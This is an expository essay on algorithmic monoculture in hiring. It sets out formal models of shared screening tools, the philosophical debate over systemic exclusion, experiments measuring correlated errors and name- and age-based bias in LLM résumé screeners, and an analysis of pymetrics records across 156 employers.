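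*Monoculture in Matching Markets*, by Peng and Garg, extends the question to many firms and to applicants with their own preferences. Every applicant has a true value that all firms want, but each firm sees only an estimate, which is that value plus a random error. The error is the same for every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture. All firms have the same cutoff because they are the same size and applicants' preferences are random. Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if the highest of their many estimates reaches the cutoff, while under monoculture they have only one estimate.

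In one of Peng and Garg's simulations, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs. The applicants' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. In the large-market limit, the cutoff under monoculture is 0.5, and an applicant's chance of a job equals their value, so someone with a value of 0.8 has an 80% chance. The average value of the people hired is 0.67, compared with 0.75 if the firms hired the best 500.

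With enough firms, polyculture comes close to 0.75 without the firms sharing any information. Almost everyone gets at least one estimate with an error near the maximum of 0.5, so an applicant's highest estimate is close to their value plus 0.5. Ranking people by their highest estimate is then almost the same as ranking them by value. Peng and Garg prove this for errors whose extreme values are rare enough, including normally distributed ones. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, also by Peng and Garg, shows that when very large errors are more common, hiring can instead approach a lottery as the number of firms grows.

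Some applicants gain from monoculture and others lose. Under monoculture, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, because an applicant who reaches one firm's cutoff reaches all of them. In the example, an applicant with a value of 0.8 has an 80% chance of their first choice under monoculture. With many independent firms, they have only a 30% chance of their first choice but will almost certainly get a job somewhere. Which they prefer depends on how much they mind the risk of having no job. An applicant with a value of 0.3 does better under monoculture, because independent firms would almost certainly all reject them.

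Peng and Garg say that their results don't address racial or socioeconomic bias in the algorithm. A group could still lose places if the shared tool undervalues its members, so the model alone can't settle the question of representation.

### Groups that send fewer applications

Peng and Garg's model applies to groups that send different numbers of applications. They cite figures from the Common App, a shared application system for US colleges, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. A single application could cost up to $100 the following year.

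Peng and Garg prove that extra applications improve an applicant's chance of getting a place under polyculture but make no difference under monoculture. Errors are independent under polyculture, so each application is another chance of a lucky score, whereas under monoculture every application gets the same score.

In the two-college market without bias, suppose everyone in group 1 applies to both colleges and everyone in group 2 applies only to their favourite. If the colleges' scores are unrelated, group 1 gets 260 places and group 2 gets 140. These numbers match the differential correlation example because a rejected applicant who applied nowhere else is in the same position as one whose second college gives the same score as the first. If both colleges use one score for everyone, each group gets 200 places. A shared tool can therefore help a disadvantaged group even if no evaluator was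 biased against it.

This result depends on people having different favourites. If everyone prefers the same college and group 2 applies only there, group 2 gets 100 of the 400 places whether or not the colleges share a score. Peng and Garg also simulated markets in which preferences overlapped to different degrees. In every setting, applicants who could send six to ten applications had a larger advantage over those who could send one to five under polyculture than under monoculture.

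### The argument that a shared tool shuts people out

Critics of monoculture often object to what it does to individuals, whichever group they belong to. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that a single employer who rejects a qualified person for an arbitrary reason doesn't wrong that person, because employers have no general duty to choose well. The moral problem starts when many employers use the same tool, or different tools trained on the same data, because a person whom the tool misjudges then has no other employer to turn to.

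Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One model finds nine of the ten but misses Juan, while an equally accurate model finds Juan but misses Alice. If every employer uses the model that misses Juan, he loses every opportunity, even though accuracy did not require excluding him. Standard measures of group fairness may not detect this, because two groups can have equal selection rates while the tool keeps misjudging the same individuals. Creel and Hellman argue that the harm is greater when the tool covers more of the market and when the opportunity matters more. As a remedy, they propose choosing at random among good models.

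In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) object to tools that become bottlenecks many people have to pass to reach an opportunity. Creel's (2025) talk abstract, *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, describes a person who meets the same model repeatedly and "might be wrongly rejected again and again".

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, quantify the concern as a ratio. They take the share of people who get a negative result from every decision-maker, which in hiring means systemic rejection, and divide it by the share expected if the decisions were independent. Suppose two employers each reject 80% of applicants. Independent decisions would leave 64% of applicants rejected by both, while identical decisions would leave 80%, so the ratio for identical decisions is 80/64, or 1.25.

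### Fixed pass marks and fixed numbers of places

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by every firm, even if all of them use the same ranking. If the first firm hires the top candidate, the second-ranked candidate becomes the best one available to the next firm. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without a job under monoculture and polyculture. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that started the formal study of monoculture.

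The two sides make different assumptions about what stays fixed. In the two-college market with unrelated scores and no bias, the cutoff is 0.894 and the colleges fill all 400 places. If they switch to one shared score but keep 0.894 as the pass mark, only 211 people pass and 189 places stay empty. If they instead lower the cutoff to 0.8, they fill all 400 places.

The measure used by Bommasani and colleagues in 2022 doesn't distinguish well between these outcomes. When the cutoff falls to 0.8, both colleges reject 80% of people, the same share as with unrelated scores. Yet the ratio rises from 1 to 1.25, because each college now rejects a smaller share of applicants, so independent decisions would produce fewer double rejections. The ratio can therefore be high because rejections fall on the same people, even when no more people go without a place.

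A fixed pass mark reasonably describes a licensing exam, or an employer that leaves a job open when nobody scores high enough. A fixed number of places describes a college match better. Most hiring is somewhere in between, because employers usually want to fill their vacancies, but no central office makes them go further down the list when their preferred candidates take other jobs.

A shared ranking can make this harder, because many employers may chase the same few people and some of their searches may fail. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that compete this way and find that the overall result can be much better if firms account for the competition than if they simply follow the algorithm's recommendation. Hedden and Raghavan accept that such congestion is an exception to their claim about numbers, but call it a small one.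 Their reply is strong where employers keep searching until they fill every job, and weaker where failed searches lead to fewer hires.

### The same people year after year

Even with a fixed number of jobs, a shared tool might leave the same people unemployed each year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that independent rankings can do this too. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B unemployed. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is unemployed again. With one shared ranking, a different candidate would be unemployed if a different candidate ranked last.

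The example shows that disagreement between employers does not guarantee turnover, but it leaves out how often employers reassess applicants. A recruiter who rereads an application may notice something new, while a stored score, such as the game results that pymetrics reused, keeps its errors. A shared tool that reassesses people often could produce more turnover than several separate tools that never do. Individuals fare worst under a shared tool that is slow to change.

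Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether polyculture is fairer because it gives more people some chance of a job. They reply that candidates differ in merit, so some may have a stronger claim to a chance than others. Even if fairness calls for chances in proportion to merit, giving everyone an intermediate chance can be further from the ideal than giving some people a job for certain. If two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the stronger one the job for certain is closer to that than tossing a coin. This argument works when the shared ranking is accurate, but it is weaker in the case of Juan, who is qualified and gets nothing because of the tool's mistake.

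### What the argument means for groups

To compare groups, Hedden and Raghavan ask how likely it is that every member of a group goes without a job. In their example, 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. Under a shared ranking, a group of ten gets no jobs only if its members take the bottom ten positions. If the firms rank candidates independently, the group can get no jobs even when the firms don't all rank it last. A candidate can go without a job even if every firm ranks them second, because each firm may have a different favourite.

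The comparison then depends on what one assumes about bias:

- If every possible ranking is equally likely, the risk is the same under monoculture and polyculture.
- If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, monoculture is riskier, because one group is certain to get nothing.
- If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture can't exclude a whole group, but polyculture still could.

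Hedden and Raghavan conclude that none of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others. However, a group can lose many of its places without losing all of them, so their comparison is of little use for determining the representation ratio, which depends on how many employers were biased before they adopted the shared tool.

Suppose ten employers have 40 places each, and two groups of 1,000 people rank the employers at random. At first, the employers' scores are unrelated, and some employers discount group 2's scores by 15%. All ten then switch to one tool that applies the same discount.

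| Employers with the discount at first | Group 2's places before the switch | Group 2's places after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0 | 135 |
| One | 182 | 135 |
| None | 200 | 135 |

The shared tool helps group 2 if all ten employers were already biased, but if only one was, the group loses 47 places because the tool spreads that employer's bias to the other nine. The zero in the first row is extreme because scores in this example can't exceed 1. The cutoff is 0.95, and no member of group 2 can score above 0.85. If scores had no upper limit, some members of group 2 would get in.

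There is evidence that real employers differ in this way. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study by Kline and colleagues in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. That makes it risky to assume that every institution starts with the same bias, as the simplest version of Kumar and Vishnoi's model does. It also means the choice of tool matters a great deal. If all ten employers adopted an unbiased tool instead, group 2 would get 200 places in every row.

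### Whether human consideration matters in itself

In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan quote and dispute, Creel focuses on résumé screening, in which software decides which applications a recruiter reads. Creel argues that only the applicants the software lets through have had a chance at the job. Under monoculture, the same people are denied that chance at every firm. They could reasonably object to such a system if a cheap alternative would give more people a chance.

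Hedden and Raghavan compare this to a sports league. A team that misses the playoffs can no longer win the championship, but it had a chance when the season began. They accept that an interview can give a rejected candidate practice or confidence, and that a fair hearing might be valuable in itself. But they think passing a screen is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if that person never learns that they passed. They therefore study a market in which algorithms make the whole decision, and argue that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

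That step is doubtful, because a person can take only one full-time job but can attend many interviews. Suppose two employers each have 50 vacancies and each interview 200 people from the same pool of 2,000 applicants. If their screening tools make unrelated choices, about 380 different people get an interview. If the employers share a tool, only 200 do, although 100 jobs are filled either way. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about film awards. Several juries can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize.

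The extra interviews can also change who gets the jobs. An applicant whom the software underrates can recover only if some employer looks at them more closely, and when employers share a tool, none may do so. More interviews can help members of a disadvantaged group overcome the tool's bias if interviewers judge them more fairly than the software does. If interviewers share the bias, the group gets more interviews but may not get more jobs.

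## Experiments on whether AI screeners share errors and group bias

Kumar and Vishnoi's model applies to AI screeners only if each employer's noise is independent of the others'. Its main version also requires all employers to discount the same group by the same proportion. Researchers can check both conditions by giving the same applications to several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

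### The parts of a score

Suppose two employers score the same applicants with the same language model. Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = applicant quality + error of the shared model + effect of the employer's own prompt or settings + run-to-run randomness.

The second part is a mistake the model makes about an applicant no matter which employer uses it, such as underrating an unusual career. A prompt is the written instruction that tells the model what to look for. Run-to-run randomness arises because a model can score the same application differently each time.

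Let V_Q, V_M, V_P and V_R be the variances of the four parts, which measure how much each part differs from applicant to applicant. If the parts are unrelated to each other, and the last two are also unrelated between employers, the correlation between the employers' scores is

ρ = (V_Q + V_M)/(V_Q + V_M + V_P + V_R).

Quality and the model's error appear in the numerator because both employers get the same value for them. Only the last two parts differ between employers, so only they are local noise. Leaving out quality gives the correlation between the employers' errors:

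ρ of errors = V_M/(V_M + V_P + V_R).

In an invented example, the variances are 60 for quality, 25 for the model's error, 10 for the prompt and 5 for randomness.

| What the employers share | Correlation of scores | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| One stored score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model and the prompt, but separate runs | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| The model only | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| No model, but 15 of the 25 is common to both of their models | 0.75 | 0.38 |
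| No errors at all | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The correlation between two employers that share a model is 0.85, whereas treating every error as local noise would give an estimate of 0.60.

A prompt that makes the model score everyone ten points lower changes none of these numbers, because the ranking stays the same. In a stable matching, the employer's cutoff would also fall by ten points, and the same people would be hired.

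### Shared mistakes in résumé ratings

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how closely the errors of 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI agree. They used 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions from public datasets, covering general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. Each model rated the fit of every résumé to every job from 1 to 10, for 1,800 ratings per model. The main prompt asked for a single score based on overall fit, experience in the field and skills, and explained what different scores should mean. The researchers also rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand, using the same criteria.

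Kim and colleagues then subtracted the human rating from the model's rating. If a model gives an applicant 8 and the human gives 5, the difference, called the residual, is 3. For each of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' residuals. In a regression on all 190 pairs, the estimated correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

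Sharing a developer raised the residual correlation between two models by only 0.021, which could be chance. Accuracy mattered more. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at between 0.30 (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 0.73 (Amazon's Nova Pro). The regression gives a residual correlation of 0.74 for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 0.61 if one is that much more accurate and the other that much less. An employer that picks a different developer from its rival therefore avoids few of the rival's mistakes, especially if both pick accurate models.

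These figures probably overstate how much error the models share, because human ratings contain errors too. If the human gives an applicant three points too few, every model that rates the applicant correctly appears to score them three points too high. Two models with unrelated errors, each as large as the human's, would have a residual correlation of 0.5 for this reason alone. Models that use a narrower range of scores than the human also have correlated residuals, because they all score weak applicants too high and strong ones too low.

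Human error could also explain part of the effect of accuracy, because the smaller a model's own errors are, the more of its residual comes from the human. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in multiple-choice tests, which use an answer key instead of human judgment. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

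Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the multiple-choice data and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the method hides the shared error. They found that the data can't be used to tell whether the excess agreement comes from shared blind spots or from question difficulty.

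It matters less to an applicant whether models make the same mistake because they are similar or because the résumé is difficult. If every model misreads an unusual résumé, every employer may reject the applicant either way.

The correlation between two models' raw ratings determines how similarly employers using them rank applicants, and it doesn't depend on human ratings. It was about 0.64 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, which corresponds to an alignment weight of about 0.45 in Kumar and Vishnoi's model. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression gives 0.88. Part of this agreement comes from real differences in applicants' fit rather than shared mistakes.

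### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate hiring. In their first simulation, every firm has the same job description and interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If all firms use one model, they interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms use a mix of models, about 20% get no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms rank applicants at random. Some of the excluded applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

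Their second simulation uses stable matching, with 60 applicants, 30 firms that each hire one person, and applicants who rank the firms at random. Half the applicants get a job whichever models the firms use. The results largely match Peng and Garg's predictions about monoculture:

- Applicants who got jobs were closest to their first choice when all firms used the same model.
- Among the markets with language models, the highest-rated applicants were least likely to be hired when all firms used one randomly chosen model.
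- Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

The best applicants did better when each firm used the newest model from one of the five companies than when firms picked from all 20 models. The newest models share more errors but make fewer of them, and in this market the greater accuracy mattered more than the loss of diversity. Kim and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but the third result supports the argument that a shared tool can help groups whose members send fewer applications.

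### Evidence from newer models

The 20 models all date from 2024 or earlier. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), the closest follow-up, tested ten openly available models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. Each model read a job vacancy and two short applicant profiles and chose whom to interview. The profiles listed a job title, degree, school, graduation year and skills. The test covered 76 occupations with ten pairs of applicants in each, and each model made 20 choices for every version of a pair.

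Bone and colleagues tested an untuned version of each model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, which the developer had trained further to follow instructions, as in the products people use. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' choices by 0.377. This measure includes agreement about who is better qualified, so it isn't comparable with the 0.65 from Kim and colleagues. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the untuned models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models', so part of the extra agreement probably comes from better judgment.

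Bone and colleagues count an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had an independent 50% chance of preferring either applicant, the share would be about 1%. The share depends heavily on the format. When post-trained models rated one applicant at a time, it was between 47% and 55%, depending on the demographic group.

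Tests outside hiring also suggest that switching to a model from another developer does little to avoid shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The leading models were more accurate than openly available ones and shared more of their remaining errors, as in the résumé ratings.

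Models can still disagree often about individual applicants. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models differed in their final judgment on 39% of résumés. Their judgments could nonetheless be fairly highly correlated. If each judgment is pass or fail, the average pair of models agrees on 74% of résumés.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* compares 50 models on six prediction tasks. It also found that the models resembled each other but rarely all rejected the same person and left them without recourse. This need not conflict with the 17.3% exclusion rate that Bone and colleagues found, because exclusion rates depend on the task, the pass mark and how many models must agree. The correlation between scores is a better guide than exclusion rates to outcomes in a stable matching.

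### How far one model disagrees with itself

Two employers using the same model can still get different scores for the same CV because of run-to-run randomness. The campaign group Privacy International tested this on two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 (*Humanless Resources?*, 2026). It posted ten identical listings for a technologist job and created ten applicants with identical CVs, each of whom applied to one listing. All ten then applied to the first listing. The group repeated the test with a legal job.

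Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Because the listings and CVs were the same, neither the applicant nor the employer's criteria can explain the differences. But the test used copies of a few CVs, so it doesn't show how large this noise is compared with the differences between real applicants. That comparison determines how much the noise lowers the correlation between employers.

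How much a model's output varies between runs depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 in tests on student essays removed between 38% and 100% of this variation, depending on the model. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports close agreement between runs even at a temperature of 1, when models scored students' conversations. Agreement ranged from 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Those models scored one narrow criterion at a time, which probably leaves less room for variation than giving a CV an overall score.

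An employer can also reduce the randomness by averaging several runs. In the invented example, if two employers share a model but not a prompt, the correlation between their scores rises from 0.85 to 0.89 when each averages 20 runs. Each employer gets a more reliable score, but the shared model's error remains, so the employers' errors also become more correlated.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these parts in a different task, in which 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. The errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591. At that level, 30 answers are about as informative as 1.65 answers with unrelated errors. Averaging each model's answers to a question raised the correlation to 0.827, but a few extreme questions inflate that figure, and methods that limit their influence give about 0.65.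 Differences between runs, which came partly from different prompt versions, accounted for at most 11% of the error variance in six of the models.

Few studies measure how the prompt affects résumé screening. Kim and colleagues compared a short prompt with a detailed one and found that the scores were strongly correlated. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), a prompt reworded by a person lowered one measure of validity by 0.06 and raised another by 0.07, while prompts reworded by a language model made little difference. These are averages, though, and a model can be equally accurate with two prompts while making mistakes about different people.

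The type of answer an employer asks for can matter more than the wording. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave 210 résumés for 14 jobs to four openly available models. They ran each model 20 times per résumé at temperature 0, because answers can still vary at that setting. For a software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5. The same model shortlisted the applicant every time, with or without the qualifications, when asked for a yes or no. Two employers could therefore use the same model and still disagree about an applicant because one asks for a score and the other for a decision.

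All four models were also more likely to choose the stronger of two applicants when that résumé came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the weaker applicant more than half the time when the stronger one came first. This error favors the same people at two employers if both list applicants alphabetically, but not consistently if the employers receive applications in unrelated orders.

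The style of an application can change an AI screener's choice. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), changes in presentation that left an applicant's competence the same reversed 29.6% of one model's choices between two résumés and 41.4% of another's. If an applicant sends the same résumé everywhere, every employer sees the same style, so two employers with the same model make the same mistake. These errors become noise specific to each employer only if applicants rewrite their résumés for each job.

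Different models can also reward the same style. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote applications and nine models judged them. The judges often all rewarded or all penalised the same features of the writing. With the worst-matched writer and judge, about 1.8 of 25 qualified candidates missed out because of the mismatch. Privacy International found that both platforms it tested scored generic CVs written by ChatGPT higher than human-written ones, even though the generic CVs left out the names of employers and universities. Its investigation is therefore evidence for both local noise and shared error.

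Developers and employers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. None of these experiments fine-tuned one model separately for two employers. The multiple-choice data from Kim and colleagues give some indication of how often such models might share errors, because they include models built from a common starting point. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds image recognition to a related text model, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from Google and a company called Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection.

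Few of these experiments reproduce a real employer's settings. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, and Bone and colleagues used short profiles instead of full résumés. Real employers may write their own criteria, add questions that disqualify applicants automatically and let recruiters overrule the score. Each of these could make two customers of one vendor disagree more than the experiments suggest. But some products have less noise than a language model. The game-based models from pymetrics, for instance, always give the same score for the same stored results.

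### Whether models favour the same groups

If models share errors about individuals, they may also share a bias against a group. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models from eight developers on about 6,000 real US job postings. For each posting, they created pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. They then asked the models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. Gao and colleagues also compared men's and women's names in the same way for 13 of the models.

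The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, invited applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. A field experiment by Kline and colleagues at 108 large US firms found a gap of 1.6 points within employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

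Most of these gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. The exception is the largest gender gap, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. This model invited only about a quarter of applicants, so its 5.8-point gap in favor of women means it invited roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. The impact ratio is 0.79, just below the rule's 0.8 threshold for scrutiny.

Bone and colleagues found similar results. They gave one applicant in each pair a name that signalled race and gender and a graduation year that signalled age, and compared eight combinations of these traits. None of the ten post-trained models significantly disfavoured Black or female applicants. Five significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 5 points, and eight favoured women, by up to 10. Before post-training, the models varied more in how they treated race. Two chose Black applicants about 7 points less often, but post-training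 almost eliminated this gap in one and slightly reversed it in the other.

For age, however, all ten post-trained models chose applicants over 45 less often than those under 35, by between 1 and 13 points. Eight of them treated older applicants worse than their untuned versions did. Bone and colleagues examined intermediate versions of one model, Olmo 3, and found that the penalty roughly doubled, from 5 to 10 points, when the developer trained the model on example answers. This stage also made the model more responsive to qualifications.

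The age penalty is the clearest case of a shared bias in these experiments, but its cause is uncertain. The profiles showed only one job title, without the work history a real résumé would include, so a model may have inferred that an older applicant had taken longer to reach the same position.

Older applicants were also excluded more often, with 20.1% rejected by nine or more of the post-trained models, compared with 14.5% of younger applicants. This difference doesn't show how many jobs older applicants would lose, because the test had no fixed number of places. Post-training increased both the models' bias against older applicants and their agreement about applicants of all ages. These have opposite effects in Kumar and Vishnoi's model, so post-training could raise or lower older applicants' share of jobs.

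Other audits found less consistent patterns. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares chatbots' ratings of résumés with and without names. Gemini gave a poorly qualified applicant a lower score when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person. Claude gave a well-qualified applicant a higher score with a man's or a woman's name, while DeepSeek did so only with a woman's. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which several models gave higher scores to résumés with women's names but lower scores to those with Black men's names. Gao and colleagues report race and gender separately, so an average for all Black applicants could hide a penalty that applies only to Black men.

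The groups relevant to hiring bias also differ between countries. Roy and colleagues tested surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have special protection under the Indian constitution. They found no significant difference in average scores or shortlisting, but changing the surname could sharply change an individual score. One model gave the same weakened IT résumé 55 with the name Pooja Nadar, from the protected group, and 78 with the name Pooja Duraisamy. In other cases, the résumé scored higher with the protected group's surname.

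In Gao and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b had almost no average racial gap, yet it made different decisions about the two applicants in 12% of pairs, favoring each racial group about equally often. Some of these differences may be run-to-run randomness, which a temperature of 0 doesn't always eliminate. If the rest come from particular names, an applicant with a penalized name would face the same penalty at every employer using that model.

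The evidence therefore only partly supports a single bias factor, because the models mostly agree on which group they favour but not on how strongly. A gap in interview rates does not give β directly, because the gap also depends on how strict the employer is. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 3.0-point gap from Llama 3.1 8B, which invited 42% of applicants, corresponds to a discount of about 5% on White names. The smaller gap from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which invited 91%, corresponds to a discount of about 20% on Black names.

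The models may also agree more closely about one group's members than about another's, which by itself would leave the first group with fewer places. Kim and colleagues did not compare groups, and Bone and colleagues report only overall agreement, not agreement for each group. Researchers could calculate each group's agreement from the scores that audits already collect.

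## What one vendor's records from 156 employers show

The best evidence from a screening tool in use comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained the records of pymetrics, which sells game-based assessments. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Each person has a single identification number, so the researchers could follow the same applicant across employers.

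Just over half of the employers have annual revenues above $5 billion, and 55% are in North America. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings. The agreement also bars the researchers from sharing the data, and their access ended in December 2025, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

### From games to a recommendation

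Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, depending on the position. In one, players pop balloons, which is meant to measure their tolerance for risk. Others measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. Nobody wins or loses, because the software only records how a person plays.

Each model compares a client's staff with other players. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the staff are usually 50 to 100 high performers, and that pymetrics chooses the comparison group to resemble the likely applicants. The model is a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into two classes, and the version they audited used 64 measurements of play. Each model favours applicants who play like that client's current staff, so two clients' models can weight the same measurements differently.

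Before releasing a model, pymetrics checks it against the four-fifths rule on a separate set of people from its database, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each protected group. If the model fails, the company looks for a fairer combination of measurements, and it releases no model if it finds none. Wilson and colleagues found that the software carried out these checks as the company claimed. The company funded that audit and four of its employees were co-authors, but the auditors state that pymetrics did not alter their methods or results. A model can pass the pre-release test and still fail the rule in use, because the people who apply for a particular job may differ from those in the database.

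The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58.2% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 41.8% as rejected, because a position receives 2,404 applications on average and recruiters can't read them all. This is plausible but not certain, since they cite research on smaller applicant pools in which candidates from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. Some clients also divided applicants into three or five tiers instead of two.

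The employers used 555 models for the 1,746 positions, and 42 of those models served more than one employer. Only 142 pairs of employers, about 1% of all possible pairs, shared a model, and very few people applied to two employers that did. When someone applies to two pymetrics clients, two different models usually assess the same stored game results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, writes that such an applicant gets "the same score, twice", but this is true only when the clients share a model.

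### Group results, position by position

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had also found no cause for concern in pooled data, but pooling can hide large gaps in individual positions.

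Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tool recommends 70% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants for the warehouse job, but 40% and 60% for the finance job. If each group applies equally often to both jobs, the pooled rates are 55% and 60%, a ratio of 0.92, while the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.67.

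Bommasani and colleagues tested every position with at least 30 applicants of known race. They defined adverse impact as an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.32% | 14.74% |
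| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 | 0.46% | 0.82% |

The last column counts applications, although Stanford HAI gives the same figures as shares of applicants. The share of applicants who applied to at least one such position is higher, at 30.70% for Black applicants and 18.53% for Asian applicants. If every group had passed screening for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. The Asian total is larger because Asian applicants sent about five times as many applications as Black applicants.

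The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with at most about 170 for the other positions tested. This is partly because the test misses some equally large gaps at positions with few Black applicants. If a job passes 42% of 30 Black applicants and 58% of a much larger comparison group, the ratio is 0.72, but the gap could still be chance. With 300 Black applicants and the same rates, the gap would be clearly significant.

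The gaps also vary by occupation. For Black applicants, the overall impact ratio was 0.94 in sales, 0.81 in computing and mathematics, and 0.65 in architecture and engineering, although the last figure comes from only eight positions. The vendor's models therefore didn't apply the single common discount that the main version of Kumar and Vishnoi's model assumes.

The cause of the gaps is uncertain. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, says in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) that the researchers have no causal evidence. She guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, someone near the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry. Training on a client's current employees could add to the gaps if those employees are not very diverse.

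Results for race and gender combined are more severe, partly because the most selected group tends to have a higher rate when there are more groups, which makes the comparison stricter. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.43%. Across all positions, the models recommended 53.0% of Black women and 52.0% of Black men. When Bommasani and colleagues compared only men and women, they found adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

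### Missing race data and multiple tests

The records don't include race for about 60% of applicants, because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for it and applicants could decline to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low, because they couldn't count affected applicants of unknown race and couldn't test positions with too few applicants of known race. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that didn't.

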